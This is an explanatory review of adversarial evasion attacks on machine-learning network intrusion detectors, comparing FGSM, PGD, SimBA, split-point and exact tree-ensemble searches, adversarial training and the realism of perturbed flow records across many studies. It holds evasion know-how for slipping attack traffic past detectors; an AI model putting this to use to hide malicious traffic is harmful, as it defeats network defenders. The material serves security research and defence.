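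The test set is part of the explanation, because only 107 of its 733,705 records were benign. A detector that flagged every record would have had accuracy and precision of about 99.99%. With so few benign records, accuracy is almost the same as the share of attacks detected, which was 92.7% at ε = 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues also report a recall of 56.3% at that budget and interpret it as a rise in missed attacks, but the two figures can't both be the share of attacks detected. The 56.3% would fit the average of the recall for each class if the detector recognised about a fifth of the benign records.

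The attack itself may also have been at fault. The researchers write that the targeted version "aims to move the dataset in the direction of the feature class", but never name "benign" as the target. If the target was each record's own label, the attack would have made malicious records look more malicious.

An untargeted version of the attack lowered all the scores from ε = 0.2. Accuracy at ε = 1 was 76.8%, so about 23% of the attacks got through. A second network that sorted traffic into five classes lost most of its accuracy by ε = 0.1 under the same attack, although many of its errors may have been mistaking one type of attack for another.

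Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that neural networks on Bot-IoT were more robust than those on NSL-KDD, an older dataset on which other researchers had succeeded with ε = 0.02. Later experiments by Zhang and colleagues make that conclusion hard to defend, because a better objective more than doubled the share of attacks that one detector missed at the same perturbation budget. A flat curve under FGSM is therefore weak evidence of robustness. But none of the later studies above attacked the Bot-IoT detector again, and the smallest change that would defeat it is still unknown.

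### Which thresholds are comparable?

The next table gives the smallest reported budgets at which each detector lost at least 10% and at least 50% of its detection, with the actual loss in brackets. For the two networks that sort traffic into 12 classes, the loss is in percentage points of accuracy. For the 2026 detector with 30 features, it is the share of correct predictions that an attack changed, averaged over three attacks.

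| Detector | Scale and features changed | Attack | 10% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roshan and colleagues | Unclear, all | FGSM | 0.003 (74%) | 0.003 (74%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Min–max, 5 plus 8 recalculated | FGSM, BIM | 0.005 (15%) | Not by 0.04 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Min–max, 5 plus 8 recalculated | Strongest universal | Below 0.010 (16–20%) | Between 0.010 and 0.025 |
| "CNN", 12 classes | Standardised, all 30 | PGD | 0.01 (14 points) | 0.05 (54 points) |
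| LSTM, 12 classes | Standardised, all 30 | PGD | 0.01 (31 points) | 0.05 (50 points) |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, 5 hidden layers | Standardised, all 78 | FGSM | 0.06 (41%) | 0.08 (75%) |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, 1 hidden layer | Standardised, all 78 | FGSM | 0.10 (30%) | Not by 0.10 |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, 1 hidden layer | Standardised, all 30 | FGSM, BIM, PGD | Not stated | Not by 0.5 (under 30%) |
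| Papadopoulos and colleagues, two classes | −1 to 1, all 10 | Untargeted FGSM | 0.2 or above | Not by 1.0 (23%) |

These numbers do not give a reliable ranking of the detectors, because differences in feature scaling alone can reverse the order. In the 2025 depth study, the features ranged from −1,000 to 1,000 even after standardisation. For a feature that reaches 1,000 standard deviations above its mean, ε = 0.1 is at most 0.01% of the range. On a min–max scale, ε = 0.005 is 0.5% of the range. The five-layer network may therefore have failed after a smaller change to some features than Zhang and colleagues' detector did, although its threshold in the table is 12 times as high.

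Roshan and colleagues also let the attacker change every feature, while Zhang and colleagues allowed direct changes to only five. Zhang and colleagues report that, on the same detector, their constraints reduced BIM's performance by more than 50%. This could account for much of the gap between the 74% of attacks missed at 0.003 in Roshan and colleagues' study and the roughly 15% missed at 0.005 in Zhang and colleagues', but differences in scaling, data and network could also contribute.

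Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between papers because they hold most things constant, and they still show large effects. The share of attacks missed was 40% with one objective and 90% with another. Accuracy fell from 85% under FGSM to 69% under PGD, and detection fell from 70% to 0% when the network was made deeper and larger. Because the attack alone can change results this much, an operator can't choose a detector by comparing results from two papers.

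### Training on perturbed records

Adversarial training tries to move the success curve to the right by including perturbed records, with their correct labels, in the training data. In its standard form, it looks for the model parameters θ that keep the error J small even after the worst change within a training budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

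The inner part is an evasion attack, usually FGSM or PGD, that searches for the most damaging change δ to record x. The outer part is ordinary training on the resulting error, averaged over all records and their labels y. Because the model changes during training, the trainer must keep generating new attacks.

Suppose a detector uses one feature. Four benign flows have values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four malicious ones have 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Any boundary between 0.4 and 0.6 classifies them all correctly, and ordinary training might settle on 0.55. The malicious flows then need perturbations of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 to reach it. If training also includes malicious flows shifted by 0.1 toward the benign ones, one of them lands at 0.5, and the boundary has to move down to 0.5. Each original malicious flow then needs a perturbation 0.05 larger, so with perturbations limited to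 ε = 0.17, one flow evades detection instead of two.

A larger training budget can cause false positives. Shifting the malicious flows by 0.25 moves one of them to 0.35, and a boundary low enough to catch it also flags the benign flow at 0.4. The operator could have got the same result by lowering the original detector's decision threshold, so a fair comparison should set the original and retrained detectors to the same false-positive rate.

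The example also shows protection beyond the training budget, because moving a single boundary helps detect every malicious flow equally. A neural network, however, can bend its boundary around individual training records. It might correctly classify everything within 0.1 of a malicious record and still classify some points 0.11 away as benign, because the training objective does not penalise that.

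Roshan and colleagues report a large improvement on traffic data. They retrained their detector separately on the output of four attacks: FGSM, PGD, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner. JSMA changes the most influential features first, and Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest change that fools the detector, here measured in the L2 norm. They also tried a defence that adds small random noise to the records and uses no adversarial examples. The table shows the share of malicious records missed.

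| Attack | Original detector | After adversarial training | With random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.003 | 74.2% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.003 | 75.5% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| JSMA | 61.5% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 70.4% | 52.3% | 47.4% |

The researchers tested the retrained detectors on old perturbed records computed against the original detector, whereas an attacker would compute new ones. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test records were also used for retraining, so the detector may have memorised them. Random noise removed most of the misses for three of the attacks without any such records. This suggests that many of the old perturbations stop working when the boundary shifts slightly, whatever the cause.

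The training and test budgets were both 0.003 for FGSM and PGD, so these results can't show whether retraining protects against larger perturbations. They also don't show how retraining affects performance on unaltered traffic. The original detector raised false alarms on 2.8% of unaltered benign records, but the paper gives no corresponding figure for the retrained detectors. On benign records altered by FGSM, the retrained detector's false alarm rate was 2.5%.

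elShehaby and Matrawy's 2026 experiments reach much larger budgets. They applied adversarial training to networks with four and five hidden layers and all 123 features, then compared them with an undefended network with one hidden layer and 30 features. At ε = 0.5, the attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the undefended network, but more than 50% and 60% of the time against the two deeper ones with ReLU. With the smoother activation functions, success against the deeper networks approached 100%.

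elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that a simple design protects better than adversarial training. Their comparison changes the depth, the number of features and the training method all at once, so it can't separate the effect of adversarial training from the rest. That would require the same network with and without it. The low success rate against the undefended ReLU network may also owe something to gradient masking, which the researchers themselves cite as the reason for ReLU's advantage.

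The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget used in adversarial training either. If it was 0.1, the deeper networks' poor results at 0.5 would show that the training doesn't protect against perturbations that much larger, but if it was 0.5, the training failed even at the strength it was meant for. Before any defence, the deeper networks detected at least 99.9% of unaltered attacks with all 123 features. The paper doesn't report their results on unaltered data after adversarial training, so it is unknown whether the training led to more missed attacks or false alarms.

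Protection can also depend on the attack method. After Wang and colleagues retrained ACID on noisy records, it resisted PGD much better than the generator-based attack. To measure how far adversarial training protects a detector, an evaluator would need to state the training budget and run several attacks newly computed on the retrained model, at budgets below and above the training budget.

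## Do tree ensembles and language models withstand larger changes?

Tree ensembles withstood large changes in one 2026 study but failed after much smaller ones in others. The most likely reason is that the studies let the attacker change different features, although no experiment has isolated the effect of this difference. A language model held up better than a tree ensemble in a September 2026 comparison, but the attack was poorly suited to fooling the language model.

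### Why a tree's score moves in steps

At each step, a decision tree compares one feature of a record with a fixed value, the split point. The result determines the next step, until the record reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Gradient-boosted models such as XGBoost add up the values of the leaves a record reaches across all their trees and convert the sum into a probability, as *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes.

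The following boosted detector is a made-up example. It has three trees with one question each, and it raises an alert when the sum of their outputs is above zero.

| Tree | Question | Value if yes | Value if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the duration below 0.25? | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | Is the duration below 0.35? | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| 3 | Is the packet rate below 0.70? | +0.1 | +0.8 |

A malicious flow with a duration of 0.20 and a packet rate of 0.80 scores 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.6, so it triggers an alert. Raising the duration to 0.24 does not change the score. At 0.25, the first tree's output changes from 1.0 to −1.0, the score drops to −0.4, and the detector classifies the flow as benign. The flow's minimum evasion budget is therefore 0.05.

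A tree ensemble's score is flat between split points, so the gradient there is zero and FGSM leaves the flow unchanged. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would report a success rate of zero even for a detector that a change of 0.05 defeats.

The ZOO attack estimates the gradient by querying the detector at two nearby points and comparing the scores. On a tree ensemble, both points usually get the same score, so the estimated gradient is zero. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that ZOO failed against XGBoost even with four times as many queries or ten times as much refinement. HopSkipJump, which needs only the detector's labels and searches along its decision boundary, did find evasions, so ZOO's failure was not evidence that XGBoost was robust.

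### Attacks that work on trees

An attacker can compute a change on a neural network and then use it against the trees. Li found that changes computed with PGD, or with gradients estimated from scores, transferred better between different types of model than changes chosen greedily, one feature at a time. A failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, because the trees' decision boundary may differ from the network's.

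Black-box searches query the trees directly, but they can miss a benign region. SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's allowed range. For the flow above, with ε = 0.2, it tries durations of 0.00 and 0.40 and packet rates of 0.60 and 1.00. Every combination leaves the sum at 0.6 or more, so SimBA fails, although any duration from 0.25 up to 0.35 would have worked.

A white-box attacker can read the split points from the model and try values on either side of each one. This finds the evasion at 0.25 immediately, but it can still miss evasions that need two changes at once. Suppose a tree gives a low value only to flows that are both long and slow. Changing either the duration or the packet rate alone does not change the score, so a search that keeps only changes that lower the score will reject both changes.

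Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, removed this limitation by writing the whole ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables record which path the flow takes through each tree, and the constraints keep the paths consistent, so that a duration can't be below 0.25 in one tree and above 0.35 in another. A solver then finds the nearest record that evades detection, or proves that none exists. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) treats this as the strongest white-box attack on trees. The attack is slow, and Kantchelian and colleagues also offer a faster search that may miss the nearest evading record.

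Kantchelian and colleagues found both boosted trees and random forests extremely easy to evade on images of handwritten digits. They then hardened a boosted model by adding evasive examples to its training data in each training round. According to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, this made the model harder to evade when attacks were limited to changing a few features, but easier when they were limited by the total size of the changes.

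### Four detectors at the same false-positive rate

Zaro ran all these kinds of attack on tree ensembles, with neural networks for comparison. He used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, because the original has errors in its flows and labels, and removed another 384,774 flows, almost all exact duplicates. That left 1.7 million flows with 82 features.

The random forest had 100 trees and XGBoost had 300. The two neural networks were a small convolutional network and an FT-Transformer, which adapts the architecture of language models to tables of numbers. Zaro trained each detector with five random seeds on 80,000 benign flows and up to 15,000 flows from each of six attack families. He set every decision threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, and all four detectors then caught at least 99.9% of unaltered attacks.

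The attacker could change 42 features, including the number, size and timing of the packets she sends, and the flow's duration. The other 40 stayed fixed, including the server's responses, the protocol, the initial window sizes and the TCP flags (markers that open, acknowledge and close connections). Budgets are on Zaro's logarithmic scale, where ε = 0.5 multiplies a typical feature by about five.

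The table gives the percentage of malicious flows that each detector caught.

| Attack | ε | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| PGD on a substitute | 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 75.8 | 97.4 |
| White-box PGD | 0.2 | – | – | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| White-box PGD | 0.5 | – | – | 22.0 | 82.4 |
| SimBA | 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
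| SimBA | 0.5 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 18.7 | 66.7 |
| Split-point search | 0.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | – | – |

The random changes moved every modifiable feature by the full budget, up or down at random. They reduced the convolutional network's performance by about three percentage points, compared with 81 under SimBA, so the network failed because of the direction of the changes, not just their size. Neither attack had much effect on the trees.

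SimBA and the split-point search could both have missed evasions, so Zaro also ran the exact search on up to 200 flows per family and seed. For each flow, the solver looked for any allowed change that would bring the score below the threshold. A flow is certified if the solver proved that no such change exists. Unlike the certificates from randomised smoothing, this proof applies to the detector itself.

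| Detector | ε | Certified detection, at least | Detection, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| XGBoost | 0.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The two limits differ because the solver left 49 flows undecided. XGBoost's 99.2% under the split-point search is below its certified minimum of 99.3%, so the two tests must have used different flows or rules. The discrepancy is too small to affect the result. Within these limits, no attack could have got more than about 1% of the tested flows past either ensemble.

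Zaro had not expected the trees to do so well. He suggests that many of their splits may use features that his attacker cannot change, but he didn't test this.

### Robustness to changes and detection of new attacks

Some researchers test detectors on altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new, "zero-day" attacks. Zaro originally planned to do the same. As a check, he removed one attack family at a time from the training data, retrained the detectors, reset their thresholds and measured how much of the missing family they caught. The results differed so much from those for altered attacks that they became the subject of his paper.

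| Family missing from training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
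| Average of the six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Known attacks, worst result for ε up to 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |

Robustness to altered attacks therefore overstates detection of unseen attack families by 24 to 72 percentage points. The two ensembles are equally robust at these budgets, yet the forest catches nearly twice as much of the unseen traffic. An altered flow stays close to an attack the detector has already learned, whereas a new family may not resemble any of them. All four detectors caught distributed denial of service, probably because it resembles the ordinary denial of service still in the training data.

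Individual results can depend heavily on the training sample. The FT-Transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four. The botnet and web-attack tests are also small, but the gaps are still 24 to 66 points without them. Zaro also tested three of the detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with three seeds and found gaps of 16.5 points for the forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the convolutional network.

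### Studies in which trees fail

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) evaded tree ensembles without querying them. They split two datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices, Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT, between a defender and an attacker. The attacker trained a substitute detector on her half and used it to alter malicious flows.

Her attack moves a flow's duration, packets sent and bytes sent towards the benign average. It starts with a small step and tries all seven combinations of the three features. If none works, it takes a larger step, up to ten times. It stops as soon as the substitute classifies the flow as benign. The attacker then tries the altered flow on the real detector.

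XGBoost's detection of distributed denial-of-service attacks fell from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection of backdoor traffic, which gives an intruder remote access, fell from over 90% to under 10% for every model. These are among the worst cases. On average across the substitutes, XGBoost still caught 64% of altered traffic, compared with 53% for a random forest, 52% for a single decision tree and 49% for a method that compares each flow with its nearest neighbours.

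The attack has no fixed ε, so its strength is hard to compare with Zaro's. On ToN-IoT, the average change in duration was between 0.10 and 1.05 seconds, depending on the attack and the model. Debicha and colleagues call such changes subtle, but whether they are depends on the flow's original duration.

*Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security* (Heydari and Nyarko, 2025) reports that PGD defeated a random forest on UNSW-NB15 with much smaller perturbation budgets (ε), measured as a share of each feature's range.

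| ε | Forest, accuracy | Forest, AUROC | Neural network, accuracy | Neural network, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 0.99 | 79% | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 70% | 0.77 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 49% | 0.55 | 48% | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 47% | 0.50 | 47% | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 46% | 0.50 | 47% | 0.50 |

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers ran PGD on a forest, which has no gradient. They may have computed the changes on the neural network and transferred them. They also don't list any features that the attacker had to leave unchanged, and they encoded categories such as the protocol as numbers. If PGD could change those numbers, it could turn one protocol into another or produce a value that matches no protocol.

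The accuracies don't measure how many attacks went undetected either, because Heydari and Nyarko altered the whole test set, including benign records. Judging from the published precision and recall, about half the records were malicious. At ε = 0.01, the forest misclassified 30% of all records, so it could have missed between zero and about 60% of the attacks.

False alarms can account for most of a large drop in accuracy. In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), a transfer attack cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.25% to 25.5%, largely because the forest flagged almost all the benign flows as malicious. It is unclear how much false alarms contributed to the drop in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, where a 12-class forest with 99.98% accuracy lost 73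 percentage points at ε = 0.01.

*Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026) measured evasion more directly. It trained a program by trial and error to disguise port scans by choosing each probe's TCP flags, delay and payload size. The program evaded XGBoost 92.9% of the time with no view of the detector's features, 61.9% with a partial view and 76.9% with a full view, so seeing the features didn't help. Two neural network detectors did no better overall and were evaded between 84% and 98% of the time.

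### A language model and XGBoost under the same attack

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that was given each flow as a line of text listing every feature's name and value. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa by training small added components that make up 0.82% of its parameters. Both models used 29 features from a version of UNSW-NB15.

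In this study, ε is how far the attack moves each malicious flow towards the benign average. The paper gives the F1 score and FPR at each strength. Because the test set has equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, recall follows from these two figures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1\,(1+\text{FPR})}{2-F_1}$$

| ε | XGBoost, recall | XGBoost, FPR | RoBERTa, recall | RoBERTa, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
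| 0 | 99.9% | 0.57% | 99.6% | 0.81% |
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 0.57% | 95.0% | 0.81% |
| 0.10 | 94.7% | 0.57% | 96.8% | 0.81% |
| 0.15 | 53.2% | 0.57% | 92.2% | 0.81% |
| 0.20 | 45.1% | 0.57% | 94.5% | 0.81% |
| 0.30 | 59.2% | 0.57% | 92.2% | 0.81% |
| 0.40 | 69.9% | 0.57% | 80.6% | 0.81% |
| 0.50 | 63.2% | 0.57% | 90.3% | 0.81% |
| 0.70 | 49.0% | 0.57% | 86.7% | 0.81% |

The models perform about equally well up to ε = 0.10. At the next strength, XGBoost's recall falls by more than 40 percentage points, as one would expect if many flows crossed the same few split points together. Its recall then partly recovers, because this attack can't stop at a smaller perturbation that would have worked. An attacker who could choose any strength in the table would do best with 0.20 against XGBoost, getting 55% of flows past it, and 0.40 against RoBERTa, getting 19% past it.

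RoBERTa's advantage may be due more to the attack than to any general robustness of language models. The attack moves traffic toward the benign average without using either detector. RoBERTa flags that average and XGBoost doesn't, so the attack is a poor way to evade RoBERTa. The researchers suggest moving toward a nearby benign flow instead. They also trained RoBERTa only once, so another training run might give different figures.

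They offer a second explanation, which they didn't test: the feature names and the structure of the text may give RoBERTa information that numerical changes affect less. Even if its robustness is real, RoBERTa is much slower than XGBoost, which processed about 5,800 times as many flows per second. RoBERTa processed a few hundred per second at most.

### Why do the results for trees conflict?

Debicha and colleagues did far more damage with a transfer attack, normally one of the weaker kinds, than Zaro did to his trees with an exact search of every change the attacker was allowed to make. The difference must therefore come from the detectors, the data or what the attacker was allowed to change, not from weak attacks on Zaro's trees.

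The choice of features is the best-supported explanation. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also attacked XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017, but allowed changes to every feature. At ε = 0.30, on a standardised scale, the evasion rate was 38.5 percentage points higher than with random changes of the same size. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from infected devices, 64.7% of altered records evaded XGBoost at ε = 0.50, compared with 26.1% with random changes. Unlike Zaro's attacker, the port-scan program could set TCP flags.

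In the language-model comparison, the researchers removed several features before training, including the server's TCP flags and the window sizes, because these might identify the test network instead of the attack. Zaro's detectors kept features of this kind, and his attacker couldn't change them. This difference fits his suggestion that fixed features protect the trees. Repeating his exact search while letting the attacker change all 82 features would test that suggestion directly.

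Budgets probably matter too. Moving a very short flow a tenth of the way to the benign average can make it hundreds of times longer, while Zaro's largest budget multiplies a typical feature by about five. Debicha and colleagues also move flows towards the benign average, and adding one second to a very short flow could also exceed any change Zaro allowed. The forest that lost 73 points at ε = 0.01 is harder to explain by budget size, although its attacker could change all 30 features, including the timestamp.

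The dataset alone is a less convincing explanation. Zaro's trees were also robust on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where the forest caught at least 99.8% of altered attacks and XGBoost at least 99.1% for ε up to 0.2. Similar flows in the training and test sets also explain little of this robustness, because the figures on CIC-IDS2017 were still 98.5% and 98.2% when he trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic. However, the two datasets have similar features, so neither result shows how the trees would perform on the 13 features that Debicha and colleagues used.

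The decision thresholds may also have differed. If nearly all benign flows score close to zero, a threshold far below the common 0.5 can still give a 1% FPR, and it catches more altered attacks. Debicha and colleagues don't report an FPR, so the threshold may explain part of their result. The threshold is unlikely to explain XGBoost's failure in the language-model comparison, where the FPR was 0.57%. It can't explain the fall in AUROC that Heydari and Nyarko report, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

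## Do large perturbations still describe traffic that could exist?

Whether real traffic could produce an altered flow record depends more on whether its features are still consistent with each other than on the size of the change. For example, any sender can delay a packet by ten seconds, which is a large perturbation. But no traffic would produce a record whose byte total was raised by one without adding a byte to any packet, even though that change is tiny. Most of the success rates above come from feature-space attacks, which edit records directly, so they include some evasions that could never reach a detector on a real network.

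### One packet changes several features

An attacker outside the network normally controls packets, not records. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) describes changes such an attacker could make, such as padding, delaying or duplicating packets, or changing the sending rate. Researchers call attacks that use these changes problem-space attacks.

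Each of these changes affects several features at once. A delay before the last packet lengthens the flow, raises the mean gap between packets and lowers the byte rate. Padding raises the total bytes and the mean packet size. The attacker can't choose these effects separately, but FGSM and PGD change each feature as if it were independent of the others.

Working backwards from a flow record to packets is harder still, because many packet sequences can give the same record and some records match no sequence at all. Cortellazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, study this difficulty in domains such as software, where features have no clear mapping back to real objects. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, define perturbations one step earlier, at the host, and argue that researchers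 should reassess the security of machine learning detectors.

Suppose a client sends four packets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 bytes over two seconds. The table shows the resulting record and a hypothetical feature-space attack on it. With ε = 0.1 on a min–max scale, the attack can change the duration by up to one second, the byte rate by up to 200 bytes per second and each packet size by up to 150 bytes.

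| Feature | Original record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 s | 3 s |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bytes per second | 500 | 700 |
| Smallest packet | 100 bytes | 250 bytes |
| Mean packet | 250 bytes | 100 bytes |
| Largest packet | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |

The altered record is inconsistent in two ways. Three seconds at 700 bytes per second would be 2,100 bytes, not 1,000, and the mean packet size is smaller than the minimum packet size.

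### Consistent, producible and harmful

A record is consistent if it obeys a given list of relations among its features, but that doesn't guarantee that any packets could produce it. For example, a record of two packets might give a smallest size of 100 bytes, a largest of 400 and a mean of 300. This obeys the relation that the mean lies between the smallest and largest sizes, but packets of 100 and 400 bytes have a mean of 250.

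El-Mahmoud and colleagues make the same distinction between records that obey the declared rules and records that some valid packet trace would produce. They add a separate test of whether a record resembles a reference sample of traffic, which a real but unusual flow could fail. Their experiments check only the declared rules. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* also checks only declared rules. It rules out negative byte counts and fractional packet counts, but acknowledges that an attacker might still be unable to produce the altered flows.

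Perturbed attack traffic may still be possible to send but no longer do harm. *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, 2023) gives the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by keeping many connections open. The attacker sends a packet on each connection every 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds.

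| Record | Shortest gap | Longest gap | Can it exist? | Does the attack still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 s | 30 s | Yes | Yes |
| Altered, first version | 22 s | 28 s | Yes | Yes |
| Altered, second version | 18 s | 32 s | Yes | No, the server closes the connection |
| Altered, third version | 26 s | 24 s | No | – |

The first two altered versions each change both features by two seconds, so the perturbations are the same size in every norm, but only one version is still an attack. The server's time limit isn't in the flow record, so no check on the record alone could determine which one.

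Vitorino addresses this by adding limits for each class of attack. In a short flood, for example, the shortest gap cannot exceed the highest value recorded for that class. This limit can be too strict, because a flood slower than any on record might still overload a weak server.

### Eight checks on denial-of-service records

Espindola and colleagues measured how often evasion and inconsistency occur together. Their neural network had three hidden layers of 100 neurons each and used 49 features, 24 describing timing and 25 describing volume. They let FGSM and PGD each change only the timing features, only the volume features or both, and ran all six combinations at 14 perturbation budgets from 0.00001 to 0.1. They then converted the altered records back to seconds and bytes to check them for inconsistencies.

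The dataset stores the total, forward and backward byte counts in two fields each, and three of the eight checks test whether the two values match. A fourth tests whether the variance of the packet sizes equals the square of their standard deviation. Three more test whether the mean packet size lies between the smallest and the largest, overall and in each direction. The last applies when the server sends no packets back, and tests whether 13 features that describe returning packets are zero. All 4,937 unaltered records passed every check that applied to them.

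The table shows the results at ε = 0.1. The fourth column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of initially detected records that evaded the detector without breaking any of the tested relations.

| Features changed | Attack | ASR | Evaded, no relation broken | Evasions that broke a relation | Mean change in correlation | Strong correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
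| Timing | FGSM | 61.5% | 60.2% | 2.0% | 0.20 | 66 of 219 |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 26.2% | 56.3% | 0.21 | 60 of 219 |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 0.9% | 98.7% | 0.07 | 0 of 219 |
| Volume | PGD | 81.35% | 0.02% | 99.97% | 0.06 | 0 of 219 |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 0.9% | 98.5% | 0.29 | 65 of 219 |
| Both | PGD | 80.85% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.27 | 63 of 219 |

The most successful attack, PGD on volume features, got 3,895 records past the detector, but only one of them passed every check. The duplicated fields probably explain many of these failures. An attack that treats two copies of a byte total as separate features will not necessarily change them by the same amount. If the network gives the copies weights with opposite signs, the attack moves them in opposite directions.

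These violations can be very small. The tolerance is 0.001 plus a hundred-thousandth of the larger value, so two copies of a 1,000-byte total fail if they differ by more than about a hundredth of a byte. The violation rates measure how many records contain a contradiction, not how large it is. Some of these records might pass the check after a slight adjustment and still evade the detector.

The low violation rate for FGSM on timing features is also limited evidence that the perturbed traffic could exist, because the only check that covers timing is the one for flows without returning packets. For example, no check requires the mean gap between packets to lie between the shortest and longest gaps, so a record with impossible timing could pass every check.

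That one check accounts for all the timing violations under both attacks. PGD failed it in 1,711 of the detected records and FGSM in only 141. The study doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that these features start at zero, their lowest allowed value, and FGSM's single gradient usually points toward lower values. PGD recalculates the gradient 30 times, so it has more chances to raise them.

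The last two columns show how the attack changed the correlations between features. Correlation describes how closely two features rise and fall together across many records, on a scale from −1 to 1. Espindola and colleagues compared the correlation of each pair of features before and after the attack. They also counted how many of the 219 strongly correlated pairs (at least 0.5 or at most −0.5) changed sign. The change in correlation generally grew with ε, even where attack success did not. For example, when FGSM could change both groups of features, fewer records evaded detection beyond ε = 0.05, but the correlations moved further from their original values.

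Counting reversed correlations and counting broken relations can give opposite results. FGSM on timing features reversed nearly a third of the strong correlations but broke few of the tested relations. PGD on volume features reversed no strong correlations but broke a relation in almost every record that evaded detection. A test set can therefore keep realistic correlations overall even when nearly every evading record in it describes impossible traffic.

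For comparison, the researchers changed the timing and length of actual packets and recomputed the flow records. None of the 219 strong correlations changed sign, and every record passed the checks. At the strongest settings, the mean change in correlation was only 0.016 for timing, 0.017 for packet length and 0.034 for both together.

It is unsurprising that these records passed, because a program that computes a mean and a maximum from the same packets can't get a mean above the maximum. The comparison confirms that the checks don't reject recomputed traffic, but it doesn't measure evasion. Changing the timestamps can regroup packets into different flows, so the researchers couldn't match altered records to the originals and calculated no success rate. The strengths of the packet changes also can't be converted to ε. The study therefore doesn't establish how many attacks could evade this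 detector by changing packets, and it covers only one trained network and one type of attack traffic.

### What happens when researchers repair the records

El-Mahmoud and colleagues let FGSM and PGD change every feature and then repaired each altered record once. The repair puts values back into their allowed ranges and restores the order of minimum, mean and maximum. It then caps the standard deviation, sets fields that don't apply to the protocol to zero and recalculates fields that depend on others. At ε = 0.1, repair cut the average attack success rate across four datasets from 63.7% to 51.5% for FGSM and from 74.6% to 58.8% for PGD.

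Zaro found that perturbation size had less effect. He checked eight identities that held for every unaltered test flow, such as the byte rate being the total bytes divided by the duration. The share of altered flows that broke an identity, averaged across the eight, was between 74% and 93%, depending on the attack and the budget. Even at ε = 0.05, it was 74% to 81%.

He then repeated most of the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. The table gives the percentage of malicious flows detected. The first pair of columns is for the most damaging of the attacks he repeated with ε up to 0.2, and the second pair is for SimBA at ε = 0.5.

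| Detector | Worst case up to 0.2, no repair | Worst case up to 0.2, repair | SimBA at 0.5, no repair | SimBA at 0.5, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| XGBoost | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 94.3 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 93.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

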